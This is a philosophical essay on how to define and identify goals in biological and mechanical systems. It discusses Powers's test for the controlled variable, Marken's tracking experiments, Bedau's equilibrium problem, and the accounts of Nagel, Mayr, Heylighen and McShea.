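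They looked most closely at a signalling network that includes the proteins ERK and RKIP. Its ten most robust end states each had an average sensitivity below 0.05, and six of them had high ERK and low RKIP, a pattern that researchers often link to tumours. A state can therefore be very robust without being good for the organism.

Most of the networks could also settle into many different states, depending on their starting levels. Etcheverry and colleagues call this "versatility" and regard it as a competence. On a plasticity account, versatility counts against a network having any one of those states as a goal, because a plastic system reaches the same end from different starting points. Each perturbation test began from the original starting levels, so the tests do not establish how plastic the networks were and are closer to tests of persistence.

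The study also lacks a random baseline for robustness. Etcheverry and colleagues generated 300 random networks similar in size and connectivity to the biological ones, but none had enough different end states to qualify for the main analysis. They therefore compared only versatility, which was below 0.026 in the random networks and averaged 0.238 in the human ones. Without knowing how sensitive random networks are, it is hard to say whether the biological networks' sensitivity is low. The study also excluded systems that often failed to settle or kept oscillating. This was reasonable in a study of steady states, but it means the results describe systems selected for settling down.

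A journal reviewer asked whether the search program was finding true steady states, so Etcheverry and colleagues tested it on two simple models whose steady states were already known. In one, a model of insulin and blood sugar, the program found both the healthy state and the diabetic one. Another reviewer cautioned against comparing types of organism, since the plant and slime mould groups each contained only one network.

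### Errors of procedure and how to spot them

Several mistakes leave recognisable traces in the data.

Lee and McShea removed every bacterial path that lasted less than two seconds. Near the top of the gradient, bacteria swimming upwards soon left the recorded area, so the cutoff probably removed more good moves than bad ones there, and more bad moves than good ones at the bottom. Persistence was −0.008 in the top band and 0.157 in the bottom one, compared with about 0.04 in between. Opposite errors at the two ends of a recorded area suggest lost paths at its edges.

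An analysis that counts only successful trials may be missing the long paths if the number of usable paths falls steeply as the starting distance increases. Reporting how many trials began at each distance would reveal this.

Persistence values can be unreliable when they come from too few moves. On the warm plate, persistence was −0.24 at a distance of 13 to 14 units, based on ten moves, and 1.00 at 16 to 17 units, based on two. The source was never more than about nine units from the start, so the person was this far away only after going a long way in the wrong direction. Large jumps between neighbouring distance bands are a reason to check the number of moves in each.

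*Leaving habits out of the baseline.* The person's persistence was about 0.19 even at distances where he usually couldn't feel the heat. Lee and McShea think this was partly because he avoided the edges and searched new places. Positive persistence where a system cannot detect the goal suggests that the baseline, R, is too low. A better baseline would be the same person searching a cold plate. If 57 per cent of his moves near the hidden target on that plate were also good, his persistence within four units of the heat would fall from 0.43 to about 0.24.

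Treating linked moves as independent makes the standard error too small, so results vary more between repeats than it predicts. Two half-second moves by a bacterium, for example, may belong to the same straight run, in which case they provide less evidence than two separate decisions. In one band, persistence was 0.036, 0.065 and 0.017 on three days, although the standard error for each day would be only about 0.01 if the moves were independent. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the days, since the chemical gradient varied by about 10 per cent.

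*Stopping too soon.* A slowly recovering system will seem to have failed if the recording ends too early. In that case, its distance from the goal will still be shrinking at the end. Etcheverry and colleagues ran their models for 2,500 simulated seconds. They classed a path as unsettled if, during the last 100 seconds, it still differed from its final value by at least 2 per cent of its total change.

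## Deciding which constant outcome is the goal

A system that keeps one outcome steady usually keeps several others steady too. The plankton's oxygen supply and distance from predators may stay constant along with the light. The signals from their light receptors will also stay constant, because the light causes them. Successful trials are consistent with any of these outcomes being the goal, and repeating the trials will not help identify it if the outcomes all still stay constant.

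### Scheffler's cat

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this problem against Braithwaite's definition in 1959, and called it the "difficulty of multiple goals". Tugby takes an example from Scheffler's 1963 book. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, and nothing comes out. If a mouse appeared, the cat would chase it, so we say it is after a mouse. But if a bowl of cream appeared within reach, the cat would go for that too. Its behaviour seems as plastic with respect to cream as to mice.

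One reply is that crouching at the hole doesn't help the cat get cream. The cat could reach the bowl just as easily from the rug, but it would be much less likely to catch a mouse there. An investigator could move the smell of mice to another hole and see whether the cat followed. If it did, but ignored a bowl of cream being moved from one distant room to another, the crouching would be directed at mice, even though the cat also likes cream.

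Tugby also discusses a bird of prey, invented by the philosopher Douglas Ehring, that systematically misses its mark and generally wounds its prey instead of killing it. In the example, the bird's real goal is to kill, so anyone who looked only for a constant outcome would identify the wrong goal. An investigator can do better by watching what the bird does next. If it attacks wounded prey again but stops once the prey is dead, wounding was only a step towards killing. If it treats wounded and dead prey the same way, a behavioural account gives little reason to say that it aims to kill.

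### Powers's test for the controlled variable

Powers developed a general procedure for choosing between candidate goals, called the test for the controlled variable. Runkel (2003) demonstrates it in *Do it yourself* with two identical rubber bands knotted together. An experimenter hooks a finger through one end, and a second person, the controller, does the same at the other. The controller tries to keep the knot over a dot on a sheet of paper. An experimenter who did not know this could use the test to find it out.

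1. *Guess a variable.* The experimenter guesses that the controller is keeping the knot over the dot.
2. *Perturb it.* The experimenter slowly pulls one end six inches away from the dot.
3. *Predict the change without control.* If a peg held the other end still, the knot would move half as far as the experimenter's finger, or three inches.
4. *Compare the prediction with what happens.* The knot hardly moves.
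5. *Check that the system causes the resistance.* The knot would also have stayed put if someone had glued it to the table. Here the controller's finger moves back six inches as the experimenter pulls.
6. *Check that the system can sense the variable.* A card that hides the knot and the dot makes control much worse, or ends it. A card that hides only the experimenter's hand makes no difference.
7. *If the guess fails, revise it and start again.*

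Runkel calls a missing effect a strong clue to control but not a proof, because there may be a simpler explanation, such as glue holding the knot in place. He thinks the opposite result is infallible: if the knot moves the full three inches, nobody is controlling it. That is too strong, because a controller who fails to stop a sudden jerk may still cope with a slow pull, and Runkel himself warns the experimenter not to pull faster than the controller can react. A full effect rules out control only for perturbations of that size and speed.

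When the two bands are identical, keeping the knot on the dot also keeps the two fingers equally far from it, so someone watching the hands would probably say that the controller was copying the experimenter. *More Mind Readings* (Marken, 2001) shows what happens when the controller's band is thicker. If it is twice as stiff, the controller needs to move only three inches to balance a pull of six. Copying the experimenter's hand would then drag the knot two inches off the dot.

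The experimenter can distinguish between another pair of possible goals by sliding the paper. If the controller moves the knot to follow the dot, the goal was to maintain the knot's position relative to the dot, not its position on the table.

### The coin game

Powers described a game in 1973 that uses the same test. The controller lays four coins on a table so that they satisfy some condition, and writes the condition down. The experimenter has to discover the condition by moving the coins or turning them over, without discussing it. If a change breaks the condition, the controller corrects it, and otherwise says "no error". The experimenter succeeds by making three changes that the controller corrects and three to which the controller says "no error".

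Experimenters often look for a shape first, but the controller might be keeping two coins heads up and two tails up, in which case sliding the coins never brings a correction. Runkel mentions controllers who arrange the coins by date, by size or alphabetically by name. The players may describe the same arrangement differently, one calling it a Z and the other an N. This does not matter if they agree about which changes are errors.

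The two kinds of change expose different mistakes. A guess is too narrow if it rules out arrangements that the controller accepts. Suppose the condition is that the coins form a straight line, and the experimenter guesses that the line must also be parallel to the edge of the table. If the experimenter turns the whole line by 45 degrees, expecting a correction, the controller will say "no error". A guess is too broad if it allows arrangements that the controller rejects. An experimenter who guessed only that the coins had to be close together might nudge one slightly out of line, expecting "no error", and see the controller push it back.

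Three changes of each kind may not be enough to rule out a wrong guess. Suppose the condition is exactly two heads, and the experimenter guesses an even number of heads. Turning over any one coin breaks both conditions, so the controller corrects it. Turning over one head and one tail breaks neither. The experimenter could make dozens of such changes and predict every response correctly. Turning over both tails would reveal the mistake, because the controller would correct four heads even though four is an even number. The best perturbation is one for which the remaining guesses predict different responses.

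### Which object is the person moving?

In a 1983 experiment, Marken used the test to find out which of two shapes a person was moving on purpose. A joystick moved both a small square and a small diamond left and right on a screen, while the computer added a separate, slowly varying random disturbance to each shape's movement. The subject chose one shape to move back and forth at will, and switched to the other whenever a tone sounded during the ten-minute run. Both shapes moved constantly, and an observer could not tell from their movements which one the subject had chosen.

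Marken calculated a "stability factor" for the square:

stability factor = (variance of joystick + variance of disturbance) / variance of the square's position.

If the joystick movements are unrelated to the square's disturbance, the two variances add up, and the factor is about 1. If the subject is cancelling the disturbance, the variance of the square's position is less than this sum, and the factor is greater than 1.

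The factor rose and fell with the tones, as expected if the subjects switched shapes each time. For one subject, it was between 1.20 and 1.43 at the end of the first, third, fifth and seventh periods, and between 0.86 and 1.13 at the end of the other three. For the second subject, the corresponding ranges were 1.62 to 2.01 and 0.73 to 1.14. When a subject moved the joystick without looking at the screen, six of the seven values were between 0.92 and 1.10, but the last was 1.26.

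That last value is a false alarm, since Marken treated anything above 1.2 as a sign of control. He put the chance of such a value at 5 per cent when the subject was not controlling the square. Over seven independent periods, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 30 per cent, so the regular alternation is better evidence than any single value. Low values showed only that the subject was not controlling the square, and Marken assumed from his instructions that the subject was then moving the diamond.

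The factors may seem small for people who were controlling the square successfully. The reason is that they were also moving it deliberately. Let r be the position where the subject wants the square and d the disturbance, and suppose the two are unrelated. With perfect control, the square is at r and the joystick's contribution is r − d, so

stability factor = (var r + 2 var d) / var r = 1 + 2 (var d / var r).

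With perfect control, the factor is 2 if the deliberate movement has twice the variance of the disturbance, but only 1.2 if it has ten times the variance.

Marken's experiment with five objects avoided this problem by using correlations. The subjects moved one object in a pattern of their own, and their responses shifted all five. The computer tracked the correlation between each object's position and its own disturbance. Marken reports that the controlled object was reliably the one whose correlation was closest to zero. He doesn't give the correlations here, but if the deliberate movement and all the disturbances are unrelated and have equal variance, perfect control would give a correlation of 0 for the chosen object and about 0.58 for each of the others. Marken's computer demonstration in *The Test for the Controlled Variable* displays these correlations while the user moves one of several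 characters.

In these experiments, the correct goal was on a short list of candidates from the start. Research on how baseball fielders catch fly balls shows how much harder it is to identify the goal without such a list. McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995) put a video camera on fielders' shoulders to record roughly what the fielders saw. According to one theory, fielders run so as to control the acceleration of the ball's image. But the acceleration varied a great deal with the flight of the ball, whereas the image followed a straight path. Marken took this as evidence that the fielders were controlling the straightness of the path. In another chapter of the same book, however, he compared computer models of a fielder and got the best fit by assuming that the fielder controls the image's velocity. If so, the straight path could be a by-product of controlling velocity.

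### A lamp beside the thermostat

Suppose a very accurate thermostat keeps its sensor and the rest of the room at 20 degrees. Someone then puts a lamp beside the sensor, which makes the sensor 3 degrees warmer than the rest of the room.

| Time | Sensor | Rest of the room |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lamp | 20 | 20 |
| Just after the lamp comes on | 23 | 20 |
| After the heater has cut back | 20 | 17 |

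The device holds the sensed temperature constant. If it had been holding the room at 20 degrees, it would not have cut back, because the room was still at 20. The reverse test gives the same result. If someone seals the sensor in an insulated box at 20 degrees and opens a window, the room gets colder and the heater does not respond.

Powers (1978) concluded in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* that control systems in general control what they sense. To make such a system useful, a designer has to ensure that its input depends only on the effect the user wants. In organisms, he argued, only effects on the input can matter to the system, and any other effects of its actions are side effects that interest an outside observer.

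This is the right conclusion for predicting what the thermostat will do. Whether the sensed quantity is always the goal is less clear, because the same argument can be repeated further inside the device. Suppose the sensor is a metal strip that bends as it warms, and someone presses on it until it bends as far as 3 extra degrees would bend it. The heater cuts back until the strip returns to its usual shape, and the sensor itself is now at 17 degrees. The constant outcome is therefore the strip's shape. Interfering with the wiring could probably show that the constant outcome is really an electrical signal. By the same reasoning, a cheetah's goal would be a pattern of activity in its nerves rather than catching the gazelle. The cheetah and the amoeba would then have little in common, although the similarity of their hunting was a reason for defining goals by behaviour.

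Alternatively, one could say that the goal is the room's temperature and that the lamp takes the thermostat outside its operating range. This fits how people talk, but an investigator could defend any choice of goal by calling the conditions that count against it abnormal.

A more useful question is how hard the two candidates are to separate. A thermostat might have sensors on three walls and respond to the middle reading. If a lamp beside one sensor makes the readings 23, 20 and 20, the middle reading is still 20 and the room stays warm. The more kinds of interference a system can withstand in this way, the stronger the case that its goal is the state of the room.

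Powers mentions a navigator who deliberately holds the compass reading several degrees off the intended course, to allow for the difference between magnetic and true north. If that difference changes along the route, the navigator will change the reading to keep the same course, so the reading is only a means of staying on course. Powers could reply that the navigator controls a more complex perception of the course. That is probably true, but this perception tracks the ship's real course over a wide range of conditions.

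### What the designer or the organism adds

People regard the lamp's effect as a fault because the thermostat's designer wanted a warm room, but that intention does not change what the device does. Tugby explains why accounts of this kind do not let the designer's intention determine the goal. A machine may have a goal its designer never intended. His example, taken from Rosenblueth and Wiener, is a weapon that turns out to be organised to kill innocent people. A designer's intention is also directed at an end, so using it to explain goals would explain one kind of purpose by another. The designer's purpose is a better guide to the thermostat's function, which is to warm the room, than to its goal.

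Biologists want to say that organisms can make mistakes, even though organisms have no designer. Barandiaran and Rama note that most theories of meaning in this area take their standard of error from natural selection, and propose taking it instead from how an organism maintains itself. Suppose an experimenter warmed only the temperature recorder in a cow's brain, and the rest of the cow cooled dangerously. By either standard, something has gone wrong, because keeping the recorder at its usual temperature normally helps keep the cow alive. Both standards explain why the response is a failure, but the cow responds as it does because of the temperature it senses.

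### Separating ends from means and side effects

To tell which of two outcomes is the goal when both usually stay constant together, the investigator has to change one and leave the other alone. The table shows what the plankton should do under three simple hypotheses, assuming they can reach better conditions by swimming.

| Perturbation | Goal is steady light | Goal is steady oxygen | Goal is steady depth |
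|---|---|---|---|
| Shade the tank, with oxygen unchanged | Swim to brighter water | No response | No response |
| Lower the oxygen, with light unchanged | No response | Swim to water with more oxygen | No response |
| Push the animals down where light and oxygen are the same at every depth | No response | No response | Swim back up |

If the animals respond only to the shade, their steady oxygen supply is a side effect and their depth is a means, which they change when the light changes. If they respond to both the shade and the loss of oxygen, they may have two goals. The investigator could then make the brightest water the poorest in oxygen and see which goal they give up.

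*Degrees of Freedom in Behavior* describes experiments in which people controlled a cursor in two dimensions. By varying the disturbances to the two dimensions, the experimenter could produce simple, coordinated patterns of movement, as if people were following a plan that linked the two. But disturbing one dimension alone produced no matching response in the other unless action and perception really were linked across the dimensions. People were therefore not trying to maintain the coordinated pattern.

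The sound of typing may be another side effect. Marken points out that each key press makes a click, but the typist may only be trying to feel the key reach the bottom. Switching to silent keys would remove the click and leave the feeling unchanged. If the typist carries on as before, the click was not the goal. Marken gives a similar demonstration in *Detection of Intention*, where several cars seem to follow a red one, but only one does so on purpose. When the user pushes the red car off its path, only the car following it on purpose responds.

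Resistance to a perturbation shows that the system controls an outcome, but that outcome may be a means to something else. In another version of the rubber-band game, the controller moves the knot slowly round the dot in a circle, taking at least ten seconds for each turn. If the experimenter pulls the knot sideways, the controller brings it back, so the knot's position passes the test at every moment. But the controller keeps changing that position to trace the circle. Someone who watched for a second might think the goal was one particular place, but after a minute they would see the circle. To rank two controlled outcomes, the investigator should look for cases where the system changes one to keep the other.

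### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

After choosing the right variable, the investigator still has to say how closely the system holds it. In the earlier example, a less accurate thermostat let the room settle at 19, 20 and 21 degrees in three kinds of weather, while a timer let it settle at 10, 20 and 30. Whether the two heaters count as different depends on how the investigator describes the goal.

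| Proposed goal | Successes with thermostat | Successes with timer |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 20 degrees | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Within 1 degree of 20 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Within 5 degrees of 20 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Within 10 degrees of 20 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The first description is too narrow because it counts every small deviation as a failure, and the last is too broad because in this weather the room satisfies it whether or not anything regulates the temperature. Any limit from 1 degree to just under 10 distinguishes the heaters. The narrowest of these is the most informative, but it holds only for the weather tested. If it were 20 degrees below zero outside, the room with the thermostat would settle at 18.

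A system's goal may also be a range. Some thermostats switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and do nothing in between. A thermostat that aims for 20 degrees also keeps the room between 19 and 21, but it responds differently to small perturbations. If guests warm the room from 20 to 20.5 degrees, it cuts its heating slightly, while the on-off thermostat changes nothing. "20 degrees" is too narrow a description of the on-off thermostat's goal, just as a guess in the coin game is too narrow if it rules out an arrangement the controller would accept.

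A description of a goal can be too broad or too narrow in the kinds of thing it covers, as well as in quantities. A cat waiting at a mouse hole might leave to drink some cream, and a critic could say that its goal was simply food, which covers both the mouse and the cream. If the cat leaves the hole for any meal and doesn't return, "mouse" is probably too narrow. If it finishes the cream and goes straight back to the hole, "food" is too broad to explain why it chose that spot. "Something that cats like" is broader still, and would barely help the investigator predict where the cat will go next.

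### When the candidates cannot be separated

Some pairs of candidates stay tied because the investigator has too few perturbations to choose from. Suppose a controller in the coin game lays out a dime, a nickel, a penny and a quarter, in that order. The condition might be alphabetical order or just this particular sequence. Every rearrangement of the four coins breaks both, so no rearrangement can decide between them. If the investigator added a half-dollar at the right-hand end, only a controller maintaining alphabetical order would have a reason to move it between the dime and the nickel.

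When the data come from a finished experiment, the investigator cannot run further tests. In 1971 Powers compared two models of rats that pressed a bar to avoid electric shocks. One model controlled the average rate of shocks, and the other controlled the probability of a shock in a fixed interval. Both models matched the rats' rate of pressing to within one press per minute. The second fitted significantly better, and Marken concludes that the rats were controlling something more like probability than rate. A model that controlled a third quantity, one that varied with both, might have fitted better still.

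In other cases, neither outcome can change without the other unless the system is altered. A device that keeps the gas in a rigid, sealed tank at constant pressure also keeps it at constant temperature, because the pressure of a fixed amount of gas in a fixed volume depends only on its temperature. Letting some gas escape would allow one to change without the other, but an investigator may be unable to do this without destroying the tank. By contrast, "20 degrees Celsius" and "68 degrees Fahrenheit" are two names for one outcome, so there is nothing to choose between.

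On a purely behavioural account, if two outcomes would stay together under every possible perturbation, there may be no fact about which one is the goal. Okasha could disagree, since he thinks a goal depends on what the system represents. If the outcomes could be separated in principle but not in practice, the sixth step of Powers's test can sometimes rule one out. For example, plankton with light receptors but no way of detecting oxygen could not be controlling their oxygen supply, even if nobody could build a tank that varied light and oxygen separately.

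## Ruling out passive return to equilibrium

The plankton may not be regulating anything. If the water in the tank gets saltier and denser with depth, a body of the right density returns to the same level however far someone pushes it up or down. A marble in a bowl does the same. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after a push, so it is both plastic and persistent. So is a damped pendulum, which friction brings to rest after every gust of wind, but few people would say either has a goal.

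In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls anything that tends towards a steady state an equilibrium system, and he calls the task of excluding the ones without goals the equilibrium problem. Bedau thinks some equilibrium systems do have goals, such as the system of kidneys and muscles that keeps the blood at about 90 per cent water.

More careful measurement does not help. A thermostat with the rule a = −9x lets a room settle only a tenth as far from 20 degrees as the weather would otherwise take it, and passive springs can do equally well. Suppose a steady push of force F moves a block by F/s when one spring of stiffness s holds it. With ten such springs, the block moves by

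F/(10s),

which is a tenth as far. The added springs remove 99 per cent of the variance that varying pushes would otherwise cause, the same share as the thermostat.

Nagel refused to accept that marbles and springs have goals, because the term would then apply to "well nigh all processes" and would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that faulty systems would also have the wrong goals. This objection is less persuasive, since on a behavioural account a thermostat with a faulty sensor may really have a different goal from the one its maker wanted.

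Another suggestion is that an equilibrium system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state. Bedau rejects this because it implies that nothing had a goal before there were people, that undiscovered forms of life have none now, and that someone could give a marble a goal by caring a great deal about it.

### Six repairs to Nagel's condition

Nagel thought that marbles and pendulums were too simple to have goals, and hoped to exclude them by requiring independent variables. Bedau found it unclear which variables Nagel meant. Bedau distinguished deflecting forces, which push a system away from its end state, from restoring forces, which bring it back, and then tried six versions of the condition.

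| What the system must have | What this is meant to exclude | The case that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| At least two independent variables governing its behaviour | The marble and the simple pendulum | The rubber and balloon pendulums meet the condition |
| At least two independent restoring forces | The rubber and balloon pendulums | The magnetic pendulum meets it |
| Independent restoring forces that are also coordinated | The magnetic pendulum | The kidneys and muscles fail it |
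| Restoring forces independent of the deflecting forces | All of these pendulums | Most systems that do have goals fail it |
| Forces that would be independent if the system itself did not balance them | Systems that balance them through laws of nature alone | The marble and bowl meet it, as shattering the bowl shows |
| No simple, direct causal link between deflecting and restoring forces | The marble and the simple pendulum | A very elaborate pendulum meets it |

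The rubber pendulum hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature. The balloon pendulum hangs from a drifting balloon, so the pull of gravity on the bob varies slightly with altitude. Each has a second independent variable, but random changes in length or height don't help the bob return. Most real pendulums have such extra variables, such as air resistance. This step is compelling because it hardly depends on intuitions about strange cases.

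The magnetic pendulum has a steel bob with a magnet beneath it, so gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. A second passive pull does not seem to give the pendulum a goal either.

Bedau then argues that the kidneys and muscles are no better coordinated than gravity and the magnet. The kidneys remove water from the blood, the muscles release water into it, and each responds only to the concentration of the blood. If the muscles release too little water, the blood becomes more concentrated and the kidneys compensate by removing less. But this doesn't distinguish them from the magnetic pendulum, whose parts also compensate for each other. Suppose gravity and the magnet each pull the bob back with 2 units of force for every centimetre it moves, and a steady wind pushes it with 12 units. The bob settles 3 centimetres out, where each pull supplies 6 units. If the magnet weakens to 1 unit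 per centimetre, the bob settles 4 centimetres out, where gravity supplies 8 units and the magnet 4, so gravity makes up for the weaker magnet without any connection to it.

### Woodfield's objection and Nagel's reply

In 1961 Nagel excluded the pendulum because its restoring force depends on the force that deflects it. If a steady wind holds the bob to one side, the pull back towards the centre must equal the push of the wind. Woodfield's 1976 book *Teleology* criticised this requirement of independence, which working goal-directed systems also fail. A thermostat would be useless if its heating did not depend on the weather.

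Nagel replied in 1977 that the forces need to be independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about. His example was again the Watt governor, whose arms move with the engine's speed only because a linkage connects them to the engine. He thought a pendulum was different because the laws of nature alone made its forces balance.

Bedau answered by imagining the bowl shattered. A push on the marble then no longer produces an opposite force, so the balance depended on the structure of the system and not only on laws of nature. A defender of Nagel could object that the broken bowl leaves no restoring force that could vary independently, whereas the disconnected governor still has its arms. Putting the marble on a board that someone can tilt at will meets this objection, because any position of the marble can then go with any force along the board. In the bowl, the curve of the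 side ties the force to the position, just as the linkage ties the governor to the engine. This is probably the most damaging step in Bedau's argument, because Nagel's revised condition fails to exclude the marble in the bowl, the case he wanted it to exclude.

The last repair, which Bedau takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, requires the link between deflecting and restoring forces to be complex or indirect. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum that hangs from a balloon by a rubber band, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The temperature of the rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

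This example is less convincing than it looks, because the traffic changes the length of the band but plays no part in the causal chain from a gust of wind to the bob's return. If the gust itself started a long chain, in which a sensor detected that the bob had moved and switched on a magnet to pull it back, the device would be much like a thermostat, and many people would say it had a goal. Bedau could deny this only by relying on an intuition that they do not share.

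A better counterexample is a bob that pushes a piston when the wind moves it. The piston drives water along a pipe and lifts a weight, and when the wind drops, the weight sinks and drives the bob back. The link is indirect, yet the device seems to have no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum, so complexity is not enough. But this device also differs from the one with the sensor in its source of energy. The sinking weight only returns energy that the wind put in, whereas the magnet draws on its own supply.

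### Behaviour that is good for something

Bedau concludes that no further condition on a system's causes will solve the problem. In his view, the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom is of no value to anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine.

He supports this with two imaginary cases. In one, a creature keeps its balance with an organ built like a marble in a bowl. In the other, people place a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how steady the surface is. In both cases the marble moves as it would in any bowl, but its behaviour contributes to a goal, which is the creature's balance or the people's measurement.

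Bedau uses "good for" to mean more than "helps to keep in existence". A plant and the vortex in a draining bath both need water, but only the plant can be better or worse off regardless of what anyone else wants, so only the plant has interests that water can serve.

The imaginary cases can also be read as ones where the marble acquired a function by serving goals the creature and the person already had. Bedau replies that belonging to a larger, complex system is not enough, because a solar system could contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal. But a solar system has no goals for its parts to serve, so this comparison cannot show whether the benefit or the existing goals gave the marble its function.

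Some passive systems also have beneficial effects. When a wave stirs up a rock pool, the water flows back to its old level, and this may well benefit the anemones that live there. The water's behaviour is persistent, plastic and beneficial, but the water has no goal. Bedau can fairly reply that he offered value only as a necessary condition, and not even a strict one, since it may be enough that someone believed or intended the behaviour to be of value. But the condition still doesn't rule out passive systems whose return to equilibrium is beneficial.

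The condition also requires different evidence. Shading a tank shows whether plankton keep the light around them steady, but to show that steady light is good for them, an investigator would have to prevent them from finding it and see whether they did worse.

### A program inside the system

According to *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea, 2023), Mayr called a process "teleomatic" if it reaches its end simply by following natural laws, as when a rock falls or hot iron cools, and "teleonomic" if a built-in program controls it, as in the development of an embryo or the behaviour of a programmed machine. The marble's return is teleomatic because neither the marble nor the bowl contains a program.

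Besides the problems with genetic programs and the knee jerk, Babcock and McShea's own account suggests another objection. Nothing inside a bacterium contains information about which direction the food is in, so an internal program alone could not direct it there.

Mayr's defender can answer that a program need not contain a route. It could be a rule for responding to what the bacterium detects, such as swimming for longer when the concentration is rising. But the Watt governor has a rule too, and only the shape of its linkage embodies it. If that shape does not count as a program, the governor has no goal on Mayr's account. If it does, the defender must explain why the curve of the bowl, which determines the force on the marble at each position, is not also a program.

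Beni and Friston build on Mayr without relying on genes. They sort systems by the "temporal thickness" of their internal models, roughly how far the models extend through time. This would exclude the marble, which has no model, but it would also make the word "goal" harder to apply to simple regulators.

### Attractors far from equilibrium

An attractor is a state or pattern that a system moves towards from a range of starting conditions and despite some perturbations. The attractor's basin is the set of states from which the system reaches it. Rest at the bottom of the bowl is an attractor for the marble, and its basin extends to the rim.

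In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen defines a goal as an attractor that is far from thermodynamic equilibrium. A system is at thermodynamic equilibrium when it has settled completely and no energy or matter flows through it. A mug of tea approaches equilibrium with a room as it cools. A mammal at 37 degrees in a room at 20 is far from equilibrium, and has to keep burning food to stay at that temperature.

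Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, contrast a ball at the bottom of a pit with a state that takes a constant supply of energy to reach and maintain. They also compare a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows it, with a sailing boat, which can zigzag against the wind. The boat uses the wind's energy, but the wind does not determine where the boat ends up.

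This suggests testing a system by cutting off its energy. The block stays where it is because its springs need no energy supply, while a thermostat without gas soon stops controlling the room's temperature. The test therefore distinguishes two systems that reduced variance by the same amount. To test plankton, the investigator could sedate some and push them down. If they return to their usual level as reliably as active plankton do, their density is probably enough to explain their return.

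The obvious counterexample is a candle flame. It leans in a draught and straightens afterwards, and it stays far from equilibrium as long as the wax lasts, but it does not seem to have the goal of standing upright. Busseniers and colleagues could reply that the parts of a goal-directed system must also work together, and that behaviour directed at one goal should fit with the rest of the system's behaviour. This may exclude the flame, but they would then have to say how much organisation is enough, a difficulty that Nagel's repairs also faced.

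The definition must also specify what has to be far from equilibrium. After a squirrel buries a nut, the nut stays in the ground without further energy, but burying it was still the squirrel's goal. The requirement makes more sense if it applies to the squirrel rather than to the nut's final state.

Barandiaran and Rama raise a different objection to treating goals as attractors. If whatever state an agent ends up in is an attractor, and attractors are goals, then the agent can never make a mistake. At the extreme, the main goal of every living thing would be to die. Heylighen's restriction rules out death as a goal, since a corpse is on its way to equilibrium, but it does not rule out milder failures. A bird that settles in the wrong valley is still far from equilibrium, and a theory of goals should be able to classify this as a mistake.

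### Systems that maintain themselves

Barandiaran and Rama look for the standard of error in how organisms maintain themselves. The heart depends on the lungs and liver, and they depend on the heart, so a heart that pumps too slowly fails by a standard that comes from the rest of the body. The marble, by contrast, does not repair the bowl, and neither decays if the marble rolls out.

Some non-living systems, such as vortices and the rolling currents in heated liquid, sustain themselves for a while. Barandiaran and Rama reply that organisms also produce their own parts and actively separate themselves from their surroundings. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* starts from the fact that self-organising processes tend to undermine themselves. For example, a vortex in a bath helps drain the water that sustains it. Linking two such processes can prevent this if each produces the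 conditions that support and limit the other.

Busseniers and colleagues define self-maintenance mathematically, using networks of chemical reactions. Consider three substances, a, b and c, and three reactions:

a → b, b → c, c → b.

Nothing produces *a*, so it runs out, but *b* and *c* keep producing each other. The reactions must also replace enough of each substance. If two units of *a* make one of *b*, and one of *b* makes one of *a*, then eight units of *a* become four, then two, then one. A set of substances is self-maintaining only if its reactions can all occur without leaving less of any substance than before.

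The pair b and c meets this definition, but a reversible reaction in a sealed flask behaves the same way and settles at ordinary chemical equilibrium. If someone adds b, some of it turns into c until the usual proportions return. Self-maintenance in this formal sense therefore does not exclude passive equilibrium unless one also requires a flow of energy or something closer to the organisation of a living cell.

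The most serious objection to an account with that requirement is that many goals have little to do with survival. Pacific salmon, for example, swim upstream to spawn and then die. Busseniers and colleagues themselves accept that a system's goals are sometimes independent of its survival or go against it.

Barandiaran and Rama can reply that an animal also maintains a way of behaving. Habits grow stronger when acted on, and a web of habits can depend on its parts much as a body does. Goals such as cooking a meal serve that larger organisation, even if they don't help to keep the body alive. On this account, smoking can be a goal even though it harms the smoker's lungs. The account fits the salmon less well, since dying after spawning ends its habits as well as its body. A homing torpedo maintains neither a body nor a web of habits, so its goal would have to belong to the people who built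 it.

### Direction from a surrounding field

McShea accepts a much broader class of cases. His field theory, which Babcock and McShea summarise in four principles, looks for the source of direction outside the system:

1. *There is a field.* A field is a physical structure that extends over a large area and affects smaller things anywhere inside it. Examples include the sound around a ship and the chemical gradient around food.
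2. *The field directs things from above.* A gradient guides a bacterium in this way. When two bacteria bump into each other, they also change each other's course, but as things of similar size.
3. *The things inside the field are persistent and plastic.* Because the field is present over the whole area, it can guide a bacterium from any starting point and again after a knock.
4. *The direction is external.* The bacterium needs machinery to detect the gradient and swim, but only the gradient carries information about where the food is.

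Babcock and McShea treat persistence and plasticity as signs of goal-directedness, not as its definition. Their theory is an empirical claim about how goal-directed systems work. They also think such systems need some freedom from the field. For example, a grain of sand can knock a bacterium off course, a second field can pull it elsewhere, and its own machinery randomly sets the direction of each new run.

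The marble moves within a gravitational field that directs it to the bottom. McShea allows that the marble is goal-directed to a small degree, and takes this as a reason to treat goal-directedness as a continuum.

The problem is that many other things would also count as goal-directed. Babcock and McShea use a beach ball on a river as an example of something inside a field, and if the current guides it towards the sea, it is hard to say why the ball should not have a goal too. Nagel wanted to avoid this result. McShea can answer that we can still use a concept that comes in degrees to distinguish things, as we do with temperature, even though everything has one.

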